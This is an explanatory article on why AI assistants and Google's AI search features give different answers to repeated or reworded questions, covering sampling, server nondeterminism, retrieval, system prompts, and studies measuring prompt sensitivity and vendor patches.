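# Why AI assistants answer reworded questions differently, and how vendors fix wrong answers

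## How a question becomes an answer

In May 2026, people who typed the single word "disregard" into Google Search got an AI-written reply that treated it as an order, instead of the usual dictionary definition. Google acknowledged that its AI Overviews, the summaries above the links, were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026).

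An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Claude from Anthropic, and Google has built similar technology into its search engine. Each of them runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. A *deployed assistant* is the complete product that the public uses, which includes the model, its standing instructions, its search system, its filters and its interface. Any of these parts can treat two questions differently even if they mean the same to a person, and a vendor who wants to correct a wrong answer has to choose which part to change.

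A parent might ask an AI assistant, "How much children's paracetamol can I give my four-year-old?" Another might type "paracetamol syrup dose 16 kg". A pharmacist would probably give both parents the same advice, but an assistant may answer them differently.

### From the query to the model's input

On a search engine, the first step is the *trigger*, the decision whether to show an AI-written answer or only ordinary links. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI overviews appear only when the company's systems find that they add something to classic search, and often they do not appear. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds a further condition, high confidence in the quality of the answer, and describes efforts to keep overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics and from "data voids", subjects on which the web holds little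 good material. An audit described by WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, found that full questions and longer searches drew overviews more often than bare keywords did. So the first parent may well get an overview where the second gets only links.

A chatbot replies to everything, if only to decline, so it has no trigger in this sense, but it does have to decide whether to search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Without a search, the answer comes from what the model learned in training. Adding "latest" or a year to a question could plausibly affect whether ChatGPT searches.

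If the system searches, it usually first turns the user's words, sometimes along with their location or stored personal details, into one or more search queries. In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as possible fan-out queries. The second adds a preference the user never expressed. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the results, for a named compound at a conference. If its memory feature is on and the user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, ChatGPT might turn a request for nearby restaurants into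 a search for good vegan ones in that city. Two people who type the same words can therefore set off different searches.

The next step is *retrieval*, which takes search queries and fetches a selection of web pages or excerpts that the model then uses to write its answer. On Google's podcast Search Off the Record, Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, described an AI Overview as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs". He said the overview then combines a selection of the results into a summary, according to the transcript published by Search Engine Journal.

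Everything that can change a search ranking can therefore change the answer. Paracetamol is the British name for the drug Americans call acetaminophen, and a parent who types one name may get pages from a different country's health service than a parent who types the other. Google says its systems understand synonyms and do not need exact words to match, which should narrow such gaps but does not guarantee the same pages for both names. Strange questions are more vulnerable to poor search results. In 2024, a search for "How many rocks should I eat?" produced an overview based on satire. Google explained that hardly any web page had treated the question seriously, and that a geological software company's website had republished the joke.

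The system now assembles the model's input. The *system prompt*, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, comes first, followed by any retrieved pages, stored memories, the earlier conversation and the user's question. A system prompt can contain rules that apply only to certain wordings. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the instructions for one of the company's models, includes guidance on over-the-counter medicines that applies "only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child". If web search is available, Claude should find the product's label and report the dose printed there. Otherwise, it should not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The question about a four-year-old meets the condition. The query about 16 kilograms does not mention a child, so the rule, read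 literally, does not cover it, although the model may infer from the weight that the patient is a child.

Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and that other chats run on unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude about a behaviour that the published text no longer mentioned. Claude's reply listed further blocks of instructions for memory, search and file creation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

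### Writing one token at a time

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of *tokens*, the units into which the software splits text. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word may be several. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then selects one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until it selects a token that marks the end of the output. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning in this way before they begin the visible answer.

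Write *c* for the complete input and t₁, t₂, t₃ for the tokens of an answer. The probability of that answer is then a product:

P(answer) = p(t₁ | *c*) × p(t₂ | *c*, t₁) × p(t₃ | *c*, t₁, t₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Since *c* appears in every factor, a change of wording can shift all of them. In an invented example, the answer to a question begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6, "No" with 0.3 and "It" with 0.1, and a rewording might move "Yes" and "No" to 0.45 each. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an answer that begins with "No" will tend to go on to justify it. A small shift like this can therefore produce fluent but opposite answers to two nearly identical questions.

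How the software selects a token also matters. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting known as *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

At T = 1 the invented probabilities stay at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and as T approaches zero the model picks "Yes" practically every time. These numbers measure how likely each token is to come next, not whether the answer is true. Even with good pages in the input, the model can produce a sentence that those pages do not support. An *ungrounded answer* is one that its cited pages do not fully support, whether or not it is true. A grounded answer can still repeat a page's mistake, so it may not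 meet the vendor's *accuracy bar*, the standard of correctness that the vendor says its answers meet.

The last step is a filter that passes the draft answer, replaces it or removes it. Google says its safety systems, including SafeSearch, keep harmful, hateful or explicit content out of overviews. Similar checks can run earlier. Anthropic's instructions for Opus 5 mention classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which can trigger a warning to the model during a conversation. They also mention a mechanism that redirects some questions, such as those on cybersecurity, from the company's Fable models to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this mechanism will sometimes catch harmless requests. A classifier that checks the question can score two wordings differently, so it may flag one and not the other. Users often cannot tell which part of the system was responsible, because a missing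 overview looks the same whether it was never triggered or a filter removed it.

### Chatbot, search answer and API

Not every product has all of these steps, so the results of testing one may not apply to another. Google Search alone has two AI features. AI Overviews appear above the links without the user asking for them, while AI Mode is a conversational interface that the user opens. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* notes that AI Mode is separate from the Gemini chatbot. Google warns that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so their responses may differ. In July 2026, critics objected to an AI Overview about preferring a doctor of one race. Google's reply that it did not see that response in the Gemini app, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Error* (2026), may have been accurate but did not help anyone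 who had used Search.

The same words can also be a different kind of request in a chatbot than in a search engine. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got an overview that seemed flirtatious. A chatbot might reasonably treat that phrase as a message from its user, but someone who enters it in a search box more likely wants to know where it comes from or how to reply to it.

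Researchers often test a model through an *API*, which gives programs access to it, rather than through an app or a search page. The API lets them send thousands of questions automatically and, with many models, set the temperature themselves. It may lack the consumer product's instructions and filters. Anthropic states that the system prompt updates for its apps do not apply to its API. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through the API, the answer was much less specific than the app's system prompt would have led him to expect, because that prompt supplies the model's name and version. An API test is good evidence about a model, but weaker evidence about the deployed assistant and weaker still about a search feature with its own trigger and retrieval.

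### Five things a tester can vary

A tester who wants to know what wording does has to change one thing at a time. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | First question | Second question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | How long do boiled eggs keep? | How long do boiled eggs keep? | The same |
| The wording (paraphrase) | How do I delete my browsing history? | How can I clear the list of sites I've visited? | The same |
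| One word (one-word swap) | Should I lend money to my brother? | Should I lend money to my sister? | No obvious reason to differ |
| A decisive detail | How many days are there in February 2027? | How many days are there in February 2028? | 28, then 29 |
| The language | Can I freeze cooked rice? | ¿Puedo congelar arroz cocido? | The same |

*Repeat variation* is the difference between answers when exactly the same question is asked again. Measuring it gives a baseline for *prompt sensitivity*, which is how much more the answers change when the question is reworded. A tester who asks each version once and gets two different answers has not yet shown that the wording caused the difference.

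A *paraphrase* rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. People can disagree about whether a given rewording qualifies. Google's example of query variety is "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and the company attributes the different responses to giving people what they are looking for. That is reasonable, since each question asks for one side of the case. The pair would therefore make a poor paraphrase test, but it would work well for checking whether the assistant mentions the drawbacks to someone who asked only about the advantages.

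In a *one-word swap*, the tester compares how the assistant handles two questions that differ in a single word. The search researcher Mitra (2026) found in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* that replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to bring up the same harmful overview. The two February questions also differ by one item, but the tester has an answer key for them and is checking for a particular mistake, giving the familiar answer to the unfamiliar question. Changing the language of a question changes its tokens and probably the retrieved pages too. It can also suggest a different country, so the tester should name the country in both versions of a question about law or emergency numbers.

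Mitra notes that search results probably also differ by place, time and user. A careful tester therefore keeps the location fixed, switches memory off, starts a new conversation for each question and asks the different wordings in mixed order over the same hours, so that a product update does not fall between them.

### Where a patch can act

A *patch* is a change a vendor makes in response to a particular reported failure, and it can act at almost any point in the chain. Google's account of its 2024 repairs covers several of these points. At the trigger, Google added restrictions for queries where overviews were not helping and improved its detection of nonsensical queries. At retrieval, it limited satire and the use of forum posts that could offer misleading advice. It also removed individual responses that broke its policies. Google says it looks for changes that help broad sets of queries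 rather than simply fixing them one by one. Removing a single response is a narrower repair, and the same complaint can lead to both kinds.

A vendor can also edit the system prompt. In the Claude prompt that Willison examined, Anthropic had added a ban on reproducing song lyrics and told the model to keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" of a refused request for the rest of the conversation. Such an edit takes effect quickly, but it works only if the model follows it. Retraining changes the probabilities themselves, but it takes longer and can change answers that were right before.

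How well a patch handles rewording depends partly on where it is applied. A block on a query has to recognise that query, so a new phrasing may get past it. A filter on the output checks the answer, so it can catch the same bad sentence whatever question led to it, as long as the sentence does not change too much. *Coverage* is the share of questions producing the bad answer that the patch stops, and *over-blocking* means withholding acceptable answers. If twenty wordings of a question produce the same wrong dose and a patch stops twelve of them, its coverage is 60 per cent. If it also removes five sound answers about other medicines, those five are over-blocking. For a subject that a vendor means to keep off limits altogether, testers measure the *blocking rate*, the share of test questions on that subject that the assistant declines to answer. The blocking rate does not measure how many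 acceptable answers on neighbouring subjects are also lost, so testers have to ask about those separately.

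## Why the same question gets different answers when repeated

People who ask an assistant the same question twice, word for word, often get two different answers. Usually only the phrasing of the answer changes, but sometimes the facts or the advice do too. Testers need to know how large this variation is before they can blame a bad answer on the wording of a question.

### Random draws

The most obvious cause is sampling. In the invented example from the previous section, an answer begins with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time, "No" 30 per cent and "It" 10 per cent. The chance that two runs begin with the same token is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so two runs differ at the first word more than half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a match to about 0.65.

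*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the draw as a kind of lookup. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Here "Yes" covers the line up to 0.6 and "No" covers the part from 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.59 gives "Yes" and 0.61 gives "No". An algorithm produces these numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. Some APIs let a tester fix the seed, but someone typing into an app normally can't.

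A vendor could turn sampling off so that the model always picks the most probable token. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this can make the text repetitive.

In a product that searches the web, an early difference can change the evidence behind an answer as well as its phrasing. The model writes its own search queries, and one different token in a query may bring back different pages. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system that receives the same message several times. It might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third.

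### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but the setting has no effect on some models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says in its documentation that this is true of its reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, checked this by sending the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice with the temperature at zero. Both runs reached the same correct value, but their visible derivations differed token by token.

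Even where the setting works, answers can vary because of how servers do arithmetic. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on the batch's size. The same question can therefore get very slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that these differences can change which token comes first when the top two scores are nearly equal. The rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

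The best-known account of this problem is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published on its research blog, *Connectionism*, in September 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the team concludes that answers vary mainly because the load on the server, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, but the team found that most individual operations give exactly the same result each time if the batch is the same.

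According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt. Rewriting the key operations so that batch size no longer affected the result made all 1,000 completions identical, but a task that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. In 50 trials of one prompt on a small open model, the normal software produced three or four different outputs and the deterministic version produced one. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and a vendor with millions of users would face that slowdown on every question.

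Completions with different wording can still give the same answer. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most probable token on 1.0 per cent of prompts. A long answer has hundreds of tokens, so it has many more chances to diverge. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, clinical prompt and seed setting at temperature zero. All twelve produced identical output on every run when the server handled one request at a time, but four varied when other requests shared the batch. The three versions of one triage answer recommended the same action, although they named different forms of shock. The output never varied for a prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's note.

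Sometimes repeating a question changes whether the answer is correct. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tested a small model on a single consumer graphics card, found that shortcuts for speeding up a server left overall accuracy about the same but changed which requests the model answered correctly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which accuracy at temperature zero moved by double-digit percentages between runs. These results come from tests of models, not deployed assistants. In an assistant that also uses random sampling, the sampling probably causes much more of the variation than numerical noise does, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the noise shifts the token probabilities and so may matter there too.

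### Changing pages, models and users

Answers can also differ because the model receives different information or because a different model handles the question. A news site may update a page between two searches, or the search engine may rank it differently. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a fixed seed cannot keep a web page from changing. To reproduce an answer exactly, a tester would also need to save the retrieved pages, the stored memories and the instructions, which outsiders can rarely do with a consumer product.

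Vendors also update their models, and some route requests between several of them. Hydari and Iqbal list routing and model version among the conditions that customers of an online service usually cannot control with a seed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI has warned developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies an identifier that helps them track changes to its system. Users who cannot see which model wrote an answer cannot tell whether a different answer came from a routing change or from random sampling.

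Personalisation is easier to spot. When Common Sense Media tested Google Search with accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area, the AI answers named nearby hospitals, local delivery services and Bay Area universities. The testers found no meaningful difference between the accounts for an 11-year-old and those for a 15-year-old.

### Repeated history questions on Google

In May and June 2026, Common Sense Media also put history questions to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Of the queries it repeated word for word, 43 per cent returned responses that differed "in material ways, such as accuracy, depth, and perspective". For "who created the first accurate world map", one overview focused on European cartographers, while another added other historical and modern figures.

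The full report gives the 43 per cent figure for a set of 278 history prompts, a total that combines both AI features and all test accounts, not for one question asked repeatedly. Fowler has since described it more narrowly in *Google's AI Search is failing kids*, an article for the same organisation. He writes that AI Overview gave materially different answers 43 per cent of the time when testers repeatedly asked "the same history question".

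According to the report's methodology section, testers often ran a prompt or its variants several times, but the number of runs is not given. The same assistant could look more or less consistent depending on that number. If it gives its usual answer 80 per cent of the time and one alternative 20 per cent of the time, two runs will differ 32 per cent of the time, but five runs will not all match 67 per cent of the time. The report also gives "accuracy, depth, and perspective" only as examples of a material difference, not as a rule that another team could apply. A short answer and a long one might count as different even if both were right.

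Most of the differences were probably of that milder kind. Common Sense Media rated 92 per cent of the history responses "adequate" or better, meaning they contained most of the major expected elements and nothing seriously misleading. If the testers compared answers in pairs, the other 8 per cent could have appeared in at most 16 per cent of the pairs, so at least 27 of the 43 percentage points would reflect differences between two adequate answers. On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time depending on the run, and AI Mode 90 to 100 per cent. The 43 per cent is therefore not an error rate, though a missing perspective can still matter to a pupil who reads only one answer.

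Google saw a draft of the report before publication and had the chance to correct factual mistakes. It told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the report's prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified those changes when it published.

### An earlier audit with a stated design

An older study, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), gives a fuller description. It tested the chatbots Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat in October 2023. Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing Chat with Gemini and Copilot, so the numbers are out of date.

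The team wrote 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine and agreed on a correct answer to each. Four people then typed every question into every chatbot, which produced 336 outputs. They started a new chat each time, worked from the same university network and collected the answers at around the same time. Two coders marked each output as true, partly true, false or no response. The team could then calculate the share of questions on which any two runs of a chatbot received different marks.

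That share ranged from 3 per cent, between two runs of Perplexity, to 53 per cent, between two runs of Bing Chat. With 28 questions, that is a range of one to fifteen changed marks. Bard answered in one run that Ukraine had not committed genocide in Donbas, and in another that this was a realistic possibility. The largest disagreement between runs of two different chatbots was 60 per cent, not much more than the 53 per cent between runs of Bing Chat. Someone who had run each product once might have put nearly all of that 60 per cent down to the choice of chatbot.

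Makhortykh and colleagues thought built-in randomness was the most likely cause, but they could not fully rule out personalisation. They also counted a move from "true" to "partly true" as a change, just like a move from "true" to "false", so the 53 per cent includes some fairly small shifts.

### Separating wording from chance

The same approach can show how much of the difference between answers comes from rewording the question. A tester first decides what counts as the same answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends requiring identical text only when the product or an audit calls for it, and otherwise comparing the outcome of the task. If every change of phrasing counted as a different answer, hardly any two runs of a chatbot would agree and the test would show nothing. The tester then asks the question many times in each wording and groups the answers that count as the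 same.

Let p(a) be the probability that the first wording produces answer *a*, and v(a) the probability that the second wording does. If the runs are independent, two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp(a)², where Σ means the sum over all possible answers. Two runs of the second agree with probability Σv(a)², and one run of each agrees with probability Σp(a)v(a). Subtracting the agreement between wordings from the average agreement within them gives

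½[Σp(a)² + Σv(a)²] − Σp(a)v(a) = ½Σ(p(a) − v(a))².

The right-hand side is zero only if each answer is equally common under both wordings. Otherwise it is positive and measures how much extra disagreement the rewording causes.

Suppose the first wording gets the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, the second gets it 60 per cent of the time, and only one wrong answer is possible.

| Runs compared | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Disagree |
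|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the first wording | 81% | 1% | 82% | 18% |
| Two of the second wording | 36% | 16% | 52% | 48% |
| One of each | 54% | 4% | 58% | 42% |

A tester who asks each wording once will see different answers 42 per cent of the time. The average disagreement within a wording is 33 per cent, halfway between 18 and 48, so repeat variation accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points and the change in wording for only 9. The formula also gives 9 points, since ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09.

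The rewording adds only nine points of disagreement, but it has cut accuracy by 30 points. The formula squares the differences, so it understates small effects even more. A fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent would add only one point of disagreement. When there is an answer key, a tester should report the accuracy for each wording as well as the agreement. The agreement measure is more useful for questions without a single correct answer, such as requests for advice.

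Smaller effects take more runs to detect. In this example, with ten runs of each wording, the measured accuracy gap has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 18 points, more than half the true gap of 30. With 40 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

### What a single run can show

A genuine screenshot proves that an assistant gave a particular answer once, which can be enough to show that a safeguard failed or that the product can make a dangerous mistake. It is weak evidence of how often the mistake happens, because people share the strange answers and not the ordinary ones. If a million people ask a question and one answer in 10,000 is absurd, about 100 people will have an absurd answer to post. Comparing two wordings from one screenshot of each is not much more reliable. In the example above, running each wording once would show the better one right and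 the worse one wrong only 36 per cent of the time, and the reverse 6 per cent of the time.

Asking many questions once each is a reasonable way to estimate an assistant's average accuracy, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to even out, but it can't show which questions the assistant reliably gets wrong. An assistant that always fails the same 20 questions out of 100 would score about 80, and so would one that has a 20 per cent chance of failing each question. The first needs repairs on those 20 subjects, while the second has a general problem that a list of failed questions wouldn't describe.

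When a vendor or journalist repeats a reported question, one good answer doesn't show that the problem has been fixed. If the bad answer appears 40 per cent of the time, a single check will miss it 60 per cent of the time. Six good answers in a row would make a failure rate that high unlikely, since the chance of such a run at that rate is just under 5 per cent. To rule out a 5 per cent failure rate with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 good answers in a row.

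## How rewording without a change of meaning alters the answer

"How do I delete my browsing history?" and "How can I clear the list of sites I've visited?" have the same answer, but a language model receives them as different sequences of tokens. No step in the software checks whether they mean the same thing.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the list for the last input token determines the probabilities for the next token. Different words start this calculation from different numbers, and the later layers don't necessarily remove the difference.

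Training may teach a model to respond differently to two wordings of the same question. A model learns to continue text as people wrote it, and people use different phrasings in different places. "Pyrexia" turns up mostly in medical writing, while "fever" is also common on parenting forums, so different text tends to follow each word. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites a 2025 finding by Aissi and colleagues that models' internal states group prompts by shared words rather than by meaning.

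### A formula for the difference

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to describe mathematically how rewording a prompt changes a model's answer. The model's internal state, the list of numbers it has calculated, is h₀ after it reads one wording and h₁ after it reads the other. They treat the rest of the model as a function that turns such a state into the logarithm of the probability of a chosen next token, y, usually the one for the correct answer.

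A Taylor expansion uses the slope of a function at one point to estimate its value nearby. In the same way, a driver can estimate where the car will be in one second from its present position and speed, as long as the speed hardly changes. For two wordings, this gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient, a list of how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The dot means multiplying each number in g by the matching number in h₁ − h₀ and adding up the results. By a standard theorem, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum can't be larger than the product of the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. So, approximately,

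|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Suppose that a state contains only two numbers, that g is (0.3, −0.4) and that rewording the question changes the state by (2, 1). The predicted change is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, which makes the token about 1.2 times as probable. The lengths of g and the change in state are 0.5 and 2.24, so the upper limit is their product, about 1.12, which would make the token about three times as probable. The limit is much higher than the prediction because it ignores direction. A rewording can change the state a lot without affecting the answer if the probability doesn't respond to changes in that direction.

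The approximation assumes the two states are close together, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to a distant one. It also covers only one token, so it can't describe how two long answers diverge.

### How well the formula fits

Liu and Chu tested eleven small models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and put each question into twelve templates, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". They also used 500 open-ended instructions.

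In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the model's internal states for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They conclude that language models scatter equivalent prompts instead of grouping them.

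That comparison is uneven because, for the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every state to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language model. If its states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if they point in much the same direction. A distance that large may also mean that the states are not close, as the method assumes, although what counts as close depends on the size of the states. And a high upper limit allows different answers but doesn't cause them.

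A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Liu and Chu ran a model on one wording, replaced its internal state at a chosen layer with the state from another wording, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between wordings by an average of 2.49 without the replacement. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced this to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. Assuming natural logarithms, one wording typically made the correct answer about twelve times as probable as the other without the replacement, and about twice as probable with the later replacement. The difference shrank in all eleven models.

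This shows that the wording affects the answer through the model's internal states, which is unsurprising because the model calculates its output from them. It doesn't show that the formula predicts how large the effect will be for a given pair of questions. As evidence for that, Liu and Chu report that models with a lower average limit tended to be less sensitive than others in their family, but each family has only two or three models, so the support is fairly weak. The formula usefully describes where differences could come from, but it can't yet be used to predict which rewordings will cause trouble.

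The experiments suggest that typos matter more than changes of vocabulary. In most cases typos changed the model's internal state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking words into different tokens, whereas paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. Their main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words matters more than shifting their positions.

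### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst wording. Another is PromptSensiScore, which Liu and Chu used to check their formula. For each question, it calculates the share of wording pairs in which only one wording gets a correct answer, then averages these shares over all the questions.

In this invented example, a model sorts messages from four patients into "urgent" and "not urgent" using four wordings of the same instruction. All four messages are urgent, and a tick marks a correct answer.

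| Message | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Correct | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 100% | 0 of 6 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% | 4 of 6 |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% | 4 of 6 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 75% | 3 of 6 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | | |

The best wording is 25 percentage points more accurate than the worst. The PromptSensiScore is the average of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5, or about 0.46. Wordings 1 and 3 are equally accurate but give different answers for half of the messages, which you can't see from the accuracy gap alone.

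A tester can also pick the best and worst wording separately for each message. Every message has at least one wording that works, but only message A works with every wording, so the best score is 100%, the worst is 25%, and the gap is 75 points. Two accurate reports of the same results could give gaps of 25 and 75 points.

In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures for classification tasks like this one. *Sensitivity* is how much the model's prediction for one item changes across wordings. Messages B and C are the most sensitive here because their labels split evenly, which a tester could see without knowing the right label. *Consistency* is how similar the predictions are for different items in the same class. Message A is more consistent with D than with B, since the model labelled A urgent all four times, D three times and B twice. An item with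 high sensitivity and low consistency is hard for the model to classify, and Errica and colleagues suggest using such items to improve a prompt.

None of these measures separates the effect of wording from repeat variation unless the tester also repeats each wording, as the agreement formula in the previous section requires. Chance especially inflates the best-to-worst gap, because the gap compares only the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. If a tester tries ten wordings once each, the best will beat the worst by about 14 points on average, by chance.

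### Early experiments

Some of the best-known figures come from models that vendors have long since replaced. Sadrieh reports that in 2024 Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst score was 9.38 per cent. Alkaeed (2026) writes in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that Cao and colleagues' benchmark assesses sensitivity question by question. If so, the 45-point gap is more like the 75-point gap in the example than the 25-point one, and it doesn't mean that a single badly worded instruction would ruin every answer.

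Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested much smaller changes on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and on Llama 2. They used 11,000 items from eleven tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and answering reading-comprehension questions, with the temperature set to zero. Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's answers, about 5 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 78.6 per cent to 78.5 with a space at the beginning and 78.4 with one at the end, so nearly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the 500 changes may have happened without the added space, because the model can answer an identical prompt differently even at temperature zero.

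Turning the question into a command, for example from "Which label is best?" to "Select the best label", also left GPT-3.5's accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.3 per cent, but it raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 41.8 to 49.4 per cent. Salinas and Morstatter found that such changes generally affected larger models less. But Sadrieh notes that in Cao and colleagues' results, the spread of scores across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

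Sadrieh's own experiments help explain why average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Across four models, the combination of a particular wording with a particular example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability in results for individual examples, and for more than 70 per cent on some tasks. Messages B and C in the table show this pattern, because the wordings that work for one fail for the other. A user therefore can't rely on one good wording for every question, although some kinds of training can reduce the problem.

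### Two studies from 2026

In a much larger experiment, Xie, Liang and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, 2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and creative writing, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

For each instruction, the team calculated the average of its eleven scores and their standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. Instructions with higher averages had smaller standard deviations, and the fitted line was

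average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

A standard deviation of 5 therefore goes with an average of about 88, and one of 15 with an average of about 77. The line accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the pattern arises because scores can't go above 100. If eleven scores average 98, their standard deviation can't exceed 7, because no score can be more than 2 points above the average. Eleven scores that average 70 could have a standard deviation of more than 40.

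The result also combines the effect of paraphrasing with other effects. Only some of the variants were strict paraphrases. Others surrounded the task with unrelated history or fiction, made it vaguer with words such as "roughly", or added typos, and the figures pool them all. Xie and colleagues scored one answer to each prompt, so the spread also includes the variation that occurs when the same prompt is repeated. They had told Grok to use the full scale and to give different scores even to answers that differed only subtly, which probably widened the spread.

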